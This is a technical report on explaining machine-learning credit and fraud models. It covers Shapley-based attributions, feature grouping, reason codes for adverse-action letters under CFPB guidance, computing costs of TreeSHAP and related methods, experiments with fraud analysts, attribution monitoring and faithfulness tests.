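A search algorithm tries different splits and measures the spread that remains within the groups, for example by adding up the squared distances from each group's average. The total is 100 without a split, about 67 with a split at a debt of 10, and 0 with a split at 15. The analyst can then report a correct figure for each group rather than a single wrong figure for both. Herbinger and colleagues search for splits that work for several features at once, because separate searches usually produce different subgroups for each feature, which are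 hard to interpret together.

Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, measured how much such splits can add. They trained a neural network to predict hourly bike rentals and drew one curve per feature. These curves accounted for 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Splitting two of the curves by subgroup raised this to 90.2%, and nearly all of the gain came from splitting the curve for hour of the day. The network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days.

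Their software keeps a split only if it adds at least one percentage point to what the earlier splits explain. Splitting the curve for working days would have added 5.5 points by itself, but it added nothing once the curve for the hour was split. An auditor could use the same rule to stop a report from growing to hundreds of charts.

An audit should include some subgroups even if they do not improve this figure. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Approval rates would not reveal this, so the auditor should also compare each feature's contributions between protected groups. Popoola and Sheppard add that explanations computed after training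 cannot certify that a model is fair in this respect, so finding no difference is only weak evidence of fairness.

### What each division of the inputs hides

The table uses the refused applicant, compared with reference A.

| Level | What the reader sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Raw columns | A car loan of 8 and a card balance of 12 | How much debt matters in total |
| Feature | Debt: −15 | Which loan is the larger, and that 5 of the 15 points depend on the missed payment |
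| Concept | Ability to repay (income and debt): −25 | Whether income or debt was the problem |
| Reason code | "Debt too high" | How many points it cost, and how high is too high |

Concepts can also hide effects that cancel out. Someone with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and a clean record scores 70, the same as reference A. Income contributes +10 and debt −10, so "ability to repay" contributes zero, and an auditor looking for heavily indebted customers would miss this customer.

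### How grouping changes the numbers

Suppose the lender stores income twice, once from the application form and once from bank data, and its formula gives each copy half the weight. Every score stays the same, but the applicant's −10 for income becomes two entries of −5. Income was tied with the missed payment for second place, and now both copies rank below the missed payment. A letter limited to two reasons would leave income out only because of how the lender stores its data.

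Adding the two entries restores the −10, but the sum of several columns' entries can differ from the result of treating those columns as one feature. Suppose another lender deducts 12 points from anyone who has all three of a low income, a high debt and a missed payment. If the analyst starts with someone who has none of these and adds them one at a time, the deduction appears only with the third. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets −4, and income and debt together get −8.

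If the lender treats income and debt as one feature, only two features remain. Each is last in half of the orders, so each gets −6. Income and debt together go from −8 to −6, and the missed payment goes from −4 to −6, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that a group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' values when three or more features interact across groups, because Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the features that take part in it. The hypothetical lender's joint deduction involves only two features, so income and debt together get −25 however the analyst groups them.

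Correlation between features can also make the two results differ if the analyst uses the conditional distribution to remove features. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, simulated a linear model with ten features. The two results agreed when the features were uncorrelated, even with interactions between pairs in different groups, and differed more as the correlation grew.

A credit example from the bank Wells Fargo shows the practical effect. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated card customers with ten features, then explained why one declined applicant's predicted risk of default was 86%, compared with 1.6% for a reference applicant. The contributions below are in log-odds, a scale on which many credit models add up the effects of features.

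| | Ten separate features | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three columns) | 1.85 + 0.98 + 1.71 = 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Length of credit history | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | −0.20 | −0.35 |

The totals hardly differ, but three of the four largest separate contributions reflect late payments, so a letter listing all four would mostly repeat one reason. After grouping, two reasons are enough to explain the decision.

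### When to group before computing

A lender should group columns before it computes attributions in these cases:

- The columns cannot change separately. Sudjianto and Burakov keep credit limit, balance and utilisation together, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, and changing one of the three alone would create an impossible record. The same applies to a category that the software stores as several yes-or-no columns.
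- The columns measure nearly the same thing, like the three for late payments. Mixing one person's values with another's could otherwise produce combinations that the model never saw in training.
- There are too many columns for an exact calculation. Jullum and colleagues calculate that sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than ten trillion.

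Grouping afterwards, by adding up the separate values, works well for a scorecard or any other model whose output is a sum of separate effects, one for each group. Jullum and colleagues prove that grouping first and grouping afterwards give the same result for such models if the groups are also independent of each other. Grouping afterwards also suits an engineer who needs to see each column's value and a total that equals their sum. For other models, the lender can compute both versions for a sample of refusals and should group first if the order of the main reasons changes.

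Grouping first makes the lender's letter harder to write, because the letter has to name something specific. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from "revolving credit" does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The lender then has to examine the individual features in the leading group. If the applicant has the same limit as the reference but twice the balance, the balance is the natural one to name.

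### How regrouping can hide a feature

Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest trying several groupings. That is good advice for exploring a model, but for letters and audits the lender should fix its groups in advance, because otherwise it could choose a grouping that hides an awkward feature.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used US census data to show that grouping a feature's values can change how important the feature appears in an explanation. They left a trained model unchanged but sorted ages into 12 bands for the explanation, using one typical age for everyone in a band. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In a model that predicts who has public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance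 of race close to zero.

In other tests, age's rank shifted by as many as 20 places for some people. The researchers retrained the model on the banded ages in those tests, so part of the shift may reflect a real change in the model.

The invented lender could do the same with debt. If its explanation tool replaces every debt from 10 to 20 with 15, the refused applicant and reference A appear to owe the same amount. The tool then attributes nothing to debt, −10 to income and −5 to the missed payment.

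The trick is easy to detect here because the applicant's score in the tool would be 50 instead of 35. Hwang and colleagues used a looser check, testing only whether the summed attributions still gave the model's original yes-or-no decision. When White and Black people were merged, about 98% of explanations passed. An auditor should therefore require the exact score and the original, unbanded values.

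### From attributions to reason codes

A reason code is a standard phrase for a main reason behind an adverse decision. Suppose the lender stores income in two columns, and the applicant's attributions against reference A are −5 and −5 for income, −15 for debt and −10 for the missed payment. The lender can turn these into reasons in five steps:

1. Keep the adverse contributions. Something that raised the score is not a reason for refusal. But a favourable column stays in until step 2 if it belongs to a group with adverse ones, or the group will look worse than it is.
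2. Group the columns. The two entries for income become one of −10.
3. Rank the groups. Debt comes first with 15 points, followed by income and the missed payment with 10 each.
4. Cut off the list by a rule set in advance. For example, the lender could add reasons until they cover 80% of the adverse points. Debt and one of the others cover only 71%, so all three stay.
5. Translate each group into words, such as "debt too high", "income too low" and "one missed payment on your credit record".

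Against reference B, the same rule would keep the missed payment and income, which cover 20 of the 22 points, and drop debt.

If the lender lists the joint deduction separately, income, debt and their combination each account for 10 points against reference A, while the missed payment by itself accounts for only 5. The combination is harder to put into a short phrase. In *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, the CFPB said it wanted to explore, among other questions, how to word such interrelationships. It also noted that the official examples of how to select reasons date from 1982.

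### How specific the words must be

The stated reason has to be as specific as the factor that lowered the score. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, gives the example of a creditor that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general, and the creditor would need to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the type of goods.

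Explanations need to be specific for practical as well as legal reasons. A customer who reads "purchasing history" cannot tell whether the creditor objected to a purchase at a pawnshop or a nightclub, or whether the purchase was even theirs. A refused applicant would have the same difficulty with "credit history", but if told "one missed payment on your credit record", they could check whether they really missed one.

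A specific phrase can still be wrong. According to the circular, if a model turned someone down because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would likely break the law, even if the creditor believes that profession predicts income. A lender that groups profession with salary under the concept "income" would make this error.

### Where to stop

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, sets no fixed number of reasons to disclose but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It gives no evidence for that number. It also requires creditors to disclose every principal reason, even if there are more than four.

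A statistical objection to cutting the list at all is that each factor's attribution depends on which other factors are in the analysis. For this reason, *ShapShift* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain why a model's predictions change between two sets of data, concludes that a fully honest presentation should always show all the factors. A list of 50 features would overwhelm most applicants, but a lender can meet most of the objection by keeping the full list on file for auditors and adding a line to the letter such as "other factors: 2 points".

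If the lender allowed only two reasons, it would have to choose between income and the missed payment, which have 10 points each. Software often breaks such ties by column order, which has nothing to do with the applicant, so it is better to list both. The lender should do the same for near-ties that could reverse if the method were rerun.

### Reasons people cannot change, and proxies

Some principal reasons are of no practical use to the applicant. For another applicant in the Wells Fargo example, a short credit history accounted for 59% of the gap, and nobody can lengthen their history at will. The commentary requires creditors to disclose the actual reasons, so the lender cannot name only the next reason, recent credit inquiries, just because the applicant can avoid them. The lender should state the short history as a reason and put any advice about inquiries in a separate sentence.

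Other features can act as proxies for a protected trait, such as postcode for ethnicity or profession for sex. A broad label such as "residential stability" would hide the postcode from the applicant and, if the lender's own reports use the same groups, from its auditors. The lender should name the postcode in the letter and keep it as a separate entry in the audit file.

The CFPB's circular warns that using a proxy may itself be illegal discrimination, and naming the proxy in an explanation does not make it lawful. When the lender draws up its list of reason codes, it should therefore have a lawyer review every feature that could act as a proxy, before the model refuses anyone.

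### Experiments on the number and form of features

Research on how much detail people can use supports short lists only indirectly. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people in an online experiment to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. A control group had no model.

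People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely than other participants did. People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, and the researchers suspected information overload. More detail could therefore make it harder for a loan officer to spot a wrong refusal.

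*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) found that people took markedly longer to apply sets of if-then rules when the rules introduced newly defined concepts. This is a reason to prefer "income" and "debt" to an invented term like "repayment capacity index", even if the invented term makes the explanation shorter.

Neither experiment involved people reading about their own refusal or compared letters with different numbers of reasons. A lender can test the effect of the number of reasons cheaply by giving half of its test readers a letter with two reasons and the other half a letter with four. Both letters would include a wrongly recorded missed payment, and the lender would count how many readers in each half find it.

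## Explanations in live operation

A lender has weeks to send a refusal letter, and a loan officer on the telephone can wait a few seconds for an explanation. A bank that checks card payments for fraud has only a fraction of a second. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud-checking system of this kind in enough detail to work out how much computing time its explanations would need.

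The model consists of 250 decision trees, each up to six questions deep. It uses 87 features, such as the amount, the distance from the cardholder's home region and the number of payments in the last hour. It scores about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08%, or roughly 3,400, turn out to be fraudulent. The bank allows 200 milliseconds (ms) to prepare the features, score the payment and explain the score. It then blocks risky payments automatically or sends them to an analyst.

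The system is a representative profile and does not belong to a particular bank. The times below are typical values for each method, not measurements of this system.

| Method | Typical time per payment | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for trees | Under 50 ms | Every payment |
| Similar past payments | About 60 ms | None |
| LIME | About 80 ms | None |
| Counterfactual explanation | About 100 ms | Blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews |
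| Rule extraction (one readable tree fitted to the model's outputs) | Too slow for live use | Weekly, for compliance records |

Explaining every payment at 50 ms each takes 210,000 seconds of processor time a day, which would keep 2.4 cores busy on average. If the busiest minute of the day brought five times the average number of payments, the bank would need about 12 cores.

Most of that work is avoidable. The model catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent, so it flags about 3,900 payments a day. Explaining only those would take just over three minutes of processor time. Mestre and colleagues want an explanation of every payment for the audit log, but a bank that keeps the right records can compute the other explanations later if someone asks.

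The plan also counts the 100 ms for a counterfactual toward the 200 ms limit, and warns that producing one for every blocked payment could exceed the limit at peak times. But customers can only dispute a block after it happens, so the bank could compute the counterfactual afterwards without delaying any payment.

The choice of SHAP as the default depends on ratings that the researchers assigned from the literature and their own judgement. They multiply each method's overall usefulness by its rating for computing efficiency, which is 4 for SHAP and 3 for counterfactuals. This gives SHAP 15.3 and counterfactuals 11.5, but the two would be level if SHAP's efficiency were also rated 3. The division into live, occasional and weekly explanations is more convincing than the ranking because it follows from when people need each explanation.

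### What drives the computing cost

The methods differ enormously in how much work they need for one payment.

| Method | What the cost depends on | Cost for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 2 to the power of the number of features | 2⁸⁷, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ subsets |
| KernelSHAP | Mixed cases × background rows | 2,222 × 100 = 222,200 scores |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Trees × leaves × squared depth | 250 × 64 × 36 = 576,000 small steps |

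The first method would take almost five billion years on a computer that scored a billion subsets a second. For KernelSHAP, the usual software draws 2,048 mixed cases plus two for each feature, and the table is based on 100 background rows. Each score requires up to 1,500 questions, six in each of 250 trees, so KernelSHAP needs about 330 million steps. That is several hundred times as many as TreeSHAP needs, although the comparison is rough because the TreeSHAP formula leaves out constant factors.

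TreeSHAP becomes slow when trees are deep, because its running time grows with the number of leaves multiplied by the square of the depth. Doubling the depth from 6 to 12 quadruples the squared term, and a full tree of depth 12 has 64 times as many leaves as one of depth 6, so the running time could rise by a factor of 256.

For shallow trees, measured times are far below 50 ms. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, timed ordinary TreeSHAP on four models of depth 6. The slowest, with 100 trees, took 0.046 ms per case in a batch of 1,000. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) confirms that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of trees, so 250 similar trees should take about 0.12 ms per case. A single live request takes longer per case than a batch because handling it adds overhead, but *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) reports that its fraud model needs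 less than 6 ms on an ordinary processor, including the SHAP values.

These benchmarks from Wettenstein and colleagues use the path-dependent variant. The interventional variant is safer for stating reasons but slower when there are many background rows, so a bank that wants it should time it with the background data it plans to use.

### Faster methods for trees

Several newer algorithms reduce the effect of tree depth on computing time. With *Linear TreeShap* (2022), the time grows in proportion to the depth instead of its square. It was the fastest of the methods tested on trees of depth 2 to 18, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it is numerically unstable, meaning that small rounding errors can grow. On models built with XGBoost, one version of Fast TreeSHAP was about 1.5 times as fast as the original, and the other was about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The faster version uses so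 much memory that it had to fall back to the slower one on some trees of depth 18.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP calculates a Shapley value as the area under a curve. If each of the other features takes the applicant's value with probability p, debt contributes −10 − 10p on average for the refused loan applicant and reference A. The −10p term is there because the joint deduction applies only if the missed payment is also present. The area under this line from p = 0 to p = 1 is −15, which is debt's Shapley value. For models with more features, the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm calculates the area from only eight points with no practical loss of precision.

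This made TreeSHAP up to 10.6 times as fast on an ordinary processor, but at most 2.3 times as fast on the models of depth 6. The fraud system would speed up more if it reported joint effects separately. On a model with 54 features and trees of depth 6, the time to compute these effects for all pairs of features fell from about 0.6 ms per case to 0.05 ms.

Graphics processors (GPUs) also help mainly with large models. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) compared one GPU with 40 ordinary processor cores on 10,000 cases. The GPU was 13 to 19 times as fast for medium and large models, but at most about twice as fast for small ones. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports an average speedup of 5.5 times over the GPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP, but warns that the test compares complete software systems and does not show that the algorithm is better.

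A live system often cannot reach these batch speeds. The fraud system receives about 49 payments a second on average, so 10,000 payments take almost three and a half minutes to arrive. In 200 ms it receives about ten.

### Networks that predict attributions

TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks or on models that a lender can only query for scores. For these, engineers can train a second network to predict the attributions. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains this network without first computing any true Shapley values. During training, the computer repeatedly draws a case and a random set of its features. The network predicts an attribution for every feature, and the training penalises it if the attributions for the chosen set do not add up to the change in score that those features produce.

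A correction then makes the total exact. Suppose the network predicted −9 for the refused applicant's income, −14 for debt and −9 for the missed payment. These add up to −32 instead of −35, so the correction subtracts one point from each and gives −10, −15 and −10. It cannot fix errors in how the network divided the points between the features.

On three datasets about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match the accuracy that FastSHAP reached in one pass. The gain was larger for images, where FastSHAP explained 1,000 small images in 0.04 minutes and KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, so it saved time overall only after about 1,500 images.

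Other researchers build the attributions into the model itself. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) describes ViaSHAP, a model that predicts each feature's attribution and adds the attributions up to get its output. On 25 datasets, the best version predicted about as well as XGBoost, and its attributions were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's. Versions built from a standard type of neural network predicted worse.

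Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, applied the same idea to a model that handles new datasets without retraining. The model took 0.06 seconds on average to predict and explain 50 cases, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds with 150 background rows. The attributions matched KernelSHAP's closely, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. But on the worst dataset the rank correlation was only 0.85, which matters to a lender that must list its main reasons in order. This comparison covered only datasets with few features, so it is weak evidence for how the method would perform on a system with 87 features.

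*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) takes a third approach, fitting a substitute model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. The paper reports producing explanations within milliseconds, 25 to 1,000 times as fast as sampling at similar accuracy. The values are exact for the substitute, so any difference between the substitute and the real model becomes an error in the explanation.

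More computing time reduces KernelSHAP's sampling error but does not correct a trained explainer's errors. Engineers should therefore compare the trained explainer's output with a slower, more accurate calculation on a few hundred cases, and repeat this whenever they retrain the model. The fraud system does not need a trained explainer because TreeSHAP is fast enough for its trees.

### When to compute an explanation

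A bank can compute an explanation at the same time as the decision, just after it, on request, or in batches. Each choice requires the bank to store different data.

| Timing | Best suited to | What to store | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the decision | Staff who must act at once | The finished explanation with the record of the decision | A slow explanation holds up the decision |
| Just after | Blocked payments and refusal letters | The inputs and model version in a queue, then the explanation | A failure loses cases from the queue |
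| On request | Rare questions about approved cases | Everything needed to rebuild the explanation, for as long as anyone may ask | Somebody deletes an old model version or its background data |
| In batches | Audits and monitoring | The inputs for the day, or a random sample of them | The result comes too late to help a particular customer |

Limits on keeping personal data will usually matter more than disk space, which is rarely an obstacle to storing attributions. Storing 87 attributions as four-byte numbers takes 348 bytes per payment, or about 1.5 gigabytes a day for the whole fraud system.

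*A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) suggests explaining only unusual payments that the model is very uncertain about, because payment systems may have less than 50 ms to decide. This suits analysts, who review the uncertain cases. But customers whose genuine payments the model confidently blocked would get no explanation, though they have at least as much reason to want one. The bank should explain every blocked payment just after the decision, however confident the model was.

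The hypothetical lender has far fewer cases, and its formula's attributions take almost no time to compute. It can compute the attribution at the same time as the decision, show it to the loan officer and archive the same numbers for the letter. This also prevents the officer and the letter from giving different reasons.

### Why the slowest 1% matters

An average can hide delays that customers notice. If 99% of explanations take 50 ms and the remaining 1% take 400 ms, the average is 53.5 ms, well below the 200 ms limit, but 42,000 payments a day exceed that limit because of the explanation alone. These delays tend to occur together at busy times, when requests wait for a free processor.

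Engineers therefore track the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Mestre and colleagues give no percentiles, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the system would meet its limit at peak times. A bank should measure the whole path under peak load, including the time requests spend waiting. It also needs a rule for explanations that take too long. The safest rule is to let the decision go ahead on time, queue the explanation and record that the analyst did not see one.

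### Experiments with fraud analysts

A fast explanation is worth showing to staff only if it helps them decide. Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real online purchases that a fraud model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation that listed six features. The researchers tested SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models.

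*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with more cases and the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could also pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, each of which counted as ten extra minutes.

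| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per case | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 |
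| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations did not improve accuracy further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down significantly. With SHAP, about 6 of the 16 extra seconds came from analysts passing on more cases.

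The most informative results are in the last two rows, where analysts saw an "explanation" made of randomly chosen features, or of useless ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase. They decided about as well with these as with the real methods, although they noticed the difference and reported less confidence and poorer information.

Accuracy is a weak measure here, because approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated how much revenue wrong decisions would cost the shop, counting a missed fraud as more serious than a blocked customer. The loss was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations, a difference that was not significant. Analysts nevertheless said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with explanations, compared with 24% without, so a bank that relied on staff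 surveys would have concluded that the explanations worked.

Three analysts are too few to settle the question, and practice may have affected their times because they saw the conditions in nearly the same order. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a better design for a similar task. Each of 24 participants, half of them security analysts, sorted alerts with all four types of explanation, in an order that varied between participants. A lender could use this design with its own loan officers.

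Neither fraud experiment directly measured over-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of the AI's wrong predictions that a person agrees with. In its experiment, people predicted incomes and repeat offending with the help of an AI model. Adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or over-reliance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model led people to follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) similarly found that when an AI agent explained why it had departed from a fraud model's score, a coherent rationale inspired confidence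 but was not evidence of better judgement.

The hypothetical lender can measure over-reliance by mixing old files with known errors into its officers' work. Suppose 20 of these files were wrongly refused because of a missed payment recorded in error. If officers let 12 of the refusals stand when they see no explanation and 15 when they see one, over-reliance has risen from 60% to 75%, and the lender should change the screen. An instruction to check the payment record first might help more than a list of attributions, because the officer would then know what to do. On the evidence so far, the lender should show explanations to officers only after such a test.

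### Monitoring attributions over time

Engineers can also use explanations to detect that a model is going wrong. A bank may learn of a fraud only when the cardholder disputes the payment, and a lender may wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays. Until then, neither can measure the accuracy of its recent decisions, but attributions for those decisions are available immediately.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that ranks features by their attributions in the training data and again in live data. The tool compares the two rankings with a score that gives more weight to the top features and equals 1 if the rankings are the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead trains a second model to tell old attributions from new ones. If the second model can do this, the attributions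 have shifted, and the features it uses show which attributions changed.

Suppose, in the running example, that applicants with one missed payment used to have debts of about 14 and now have debts of about 16. The average debt has barely moved, but these applicants now trigger the joint deduction. Against reference A, the attribution for debt goes from −4 to −11 and the one for the missed payment from −5 to −10. An engineer would see the jump within days, long before the first of these applicants defaulted, and could check whether they are in fact riskier.

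Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they cannot reveal a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs the same. If a recession made everyone less likely to repay but applications looked the same as before, every attribution would stay the same, and only repayment data would reveal the problem.

Attribution monitoring can also miss changes in the inputs. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to test data and compared the features TreeSHAP ranked highest before and after. On one artificial dataset, the AUC of one model, a measure of how well the model ranks cases, fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but the top five features and their order did not change.

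In another test, they altered age and race in records of criminal defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly classed as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other. Age was not among the top five features before or after, so the ranking did not reveal that it had been altered. These tests averaged the sizes of attributions, which hides their direction and any differences between groups. A method that compares the full set of attributions might have done better, but a bank should still check error rates for each group once it knows the outcomes.

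Monitoring attributions can also raise false alarms. When Zafar and colleagues added a different kind of noise to data on household spending, one model's AUC fell only from 87.0% to 86.6%, but just a third of the top three features kept their rank. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) explains that a change in an important feature can mislead because the model may still perform well. In fraud detection, some shift in the attributions is normal because criminals keep changing their methods.

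Zafar and colleagues propose combining TreeSHAP with three other signals and raising an alarm if any of them changes. Their system raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUC fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The data changed in every test, so the results do not show how often the system would raise an alarm when the data had not changed. The researchers acknowledge that staff could tire of the alarms.

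Checking many features separately causes more false alarms. If the bank tests each of its 87 features daily and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about six false alarms a week. It can reduce them by testing all the features together, or by acting only on changes that last several days. It must also keep the reference input fixed, because a new one would shift the attributions even if nothing else changed.

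A random 1% sample of payments would give the fraud system 42,000 cases a day to monitor. Even at 50 ms each, explaining them overnight would take 35 minutes on one processor core. The sample should include approved payments, because a change that makes the model miss fraud will not show up among the payments it blocks. When an alarm persists, analysts can investigate a few hundred of the affected payments by hand to estimate the model's accuracy without waiting for customers to complain.

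## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A bank that uses attributions in letters, audits or monitoring relies on them to describe the model correctly. Nobody can check this by reading them, because a wrong attribution can look as plausible as a right one. Researchers use four main kinds of test. The strongest compares an explanation with a known answer, and the weakest only checks that the explanation changes when the model does.

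### Models with known answers

An engineer who knows the model's formula can work out the correct explanation by hand. The invented lender could run a new SHAP tool on its own formula, with reference A, and expect −10 for income, −15 for debt and −10 for the missed payment. If the tool returned −20 for debt, the lender would have found a fault before any applicant saw a wrong explanation.

Benchmarks apply the same idea to data that researchers generate from formulas. Katakam built three datasets to test AGOP-IxG, a new attribution method. Each dataset has 5,000 cases, three classes and 20 features, and most of the features are pure noise. Each class has its own formula, and a case belongs to the class whose formula, plus a small random error, gives the highest result.

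- The linear formulas give five features fixed weights.
- The sparse nonlinear formulas combine five features in terms such as sin(x₀) + x₁² and x₂x₃ + x₄.
- The interaction formulas use six features, mostly multiplied together, as in x₀x₁ + x₂.

Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five methods. The simplest, input × gradient, multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. AGOP-IxG first filters the gradient, keeping only the directions that matter across the whole training set, and then multiplies it by the feature's difference from its average. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the correct attributions, where 1 is perfect, followed by the share of the attribution that went to noise features.

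| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |

LIME fits a linear model, so it did well on the linear data and worst on the rest. Even the best method ranked the features only roughly correctly on the nonlinear data.

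The design favours AGOP-IxG. For the nonlinear datasets, Katakam calculated the correct attributions by multiplying each feature's value by the gradient of the true formula, which is close to what AGOP-IxG does with the network. Suppose x₀, x₁ and x₂ all equal 1 and the formula is x₀x₁ + x₂. Katakam's method gives the three features equal weight, but the exact Shapley values against a reference of zero are ½, ½ and 1. SHAP would therefore score lower even if it calculated the Shapley values correctly.

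The noise measure is also doubtful. On the two nonlinear datasets, the network learned every training label, including those that random error had made wrong, and it may have used noise features to do this. If so, a method that gave those features some weight would be faithful to the network, although not to the formula behind the data. The lender's test on its own formula avoids this problem because the formula is the model.

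The study used one type of network and four random seeds. AGOP-IxG also needs gradients, so it would not work on a lender's decision trees. Another set of test data, XAI-Bench, includes a stepwise function whose jumps resemble the lender's joint deduction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses XAI-Bench to compare explanation methods with randomly drawn importances, which are a sensible minimum for any method to beat.

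### Removing features and watching the score

For most real models, nobody knows the correct attributions. An engineer can still remove features in order of their supposed importance, replacing each one's value with the reference's, and watch how quickly the score moves.

The refused applicant starts with a score of 35. Setting debt to reference A's value raises the score to 55, clearing the missed payment then raises it to 60, and setting income to A's value raises it to 70. If a ranking wrongly put income first, the score would reach only 45 after one step.

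If the engineer instead changes one feature at a time and restores it before changing the next, the gains are 20 for debt, 15 for the missed payment and 10 for income. They add up to 45, although the whole gap is 35. Lowering the debt and clearing the missed payment each cancel the joint 10-point deduction, so the engineer counts those 10 points twice.

These single gains are themselves a type of attribution called occlusion. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single combination of features, because it measures what a feature contributes when all the others are present.

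*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a common measure called the Faithfulness Estimate, which compares attributions with the changes in a prediction when features change, on a scale from −1 to 1. Correlating the applicant's exact Shapley values with the three single gains gives 0.87. Occlusion scores 1 because it is the same calculation as the test. A score below 1 may therefore show only that a method treats joint effects differently from the test.

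*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pointed out that the number of features removed together also matters. Removing features in random order gives the applicant an average score of 50 after one step and 61.7 after two. Removing debt and then the missed payment gives 55 and 60, so the second score is worse than the random average even though the Shapley values are exact. An engineer should compare the scores at every step with those from random orders, over many applicants.

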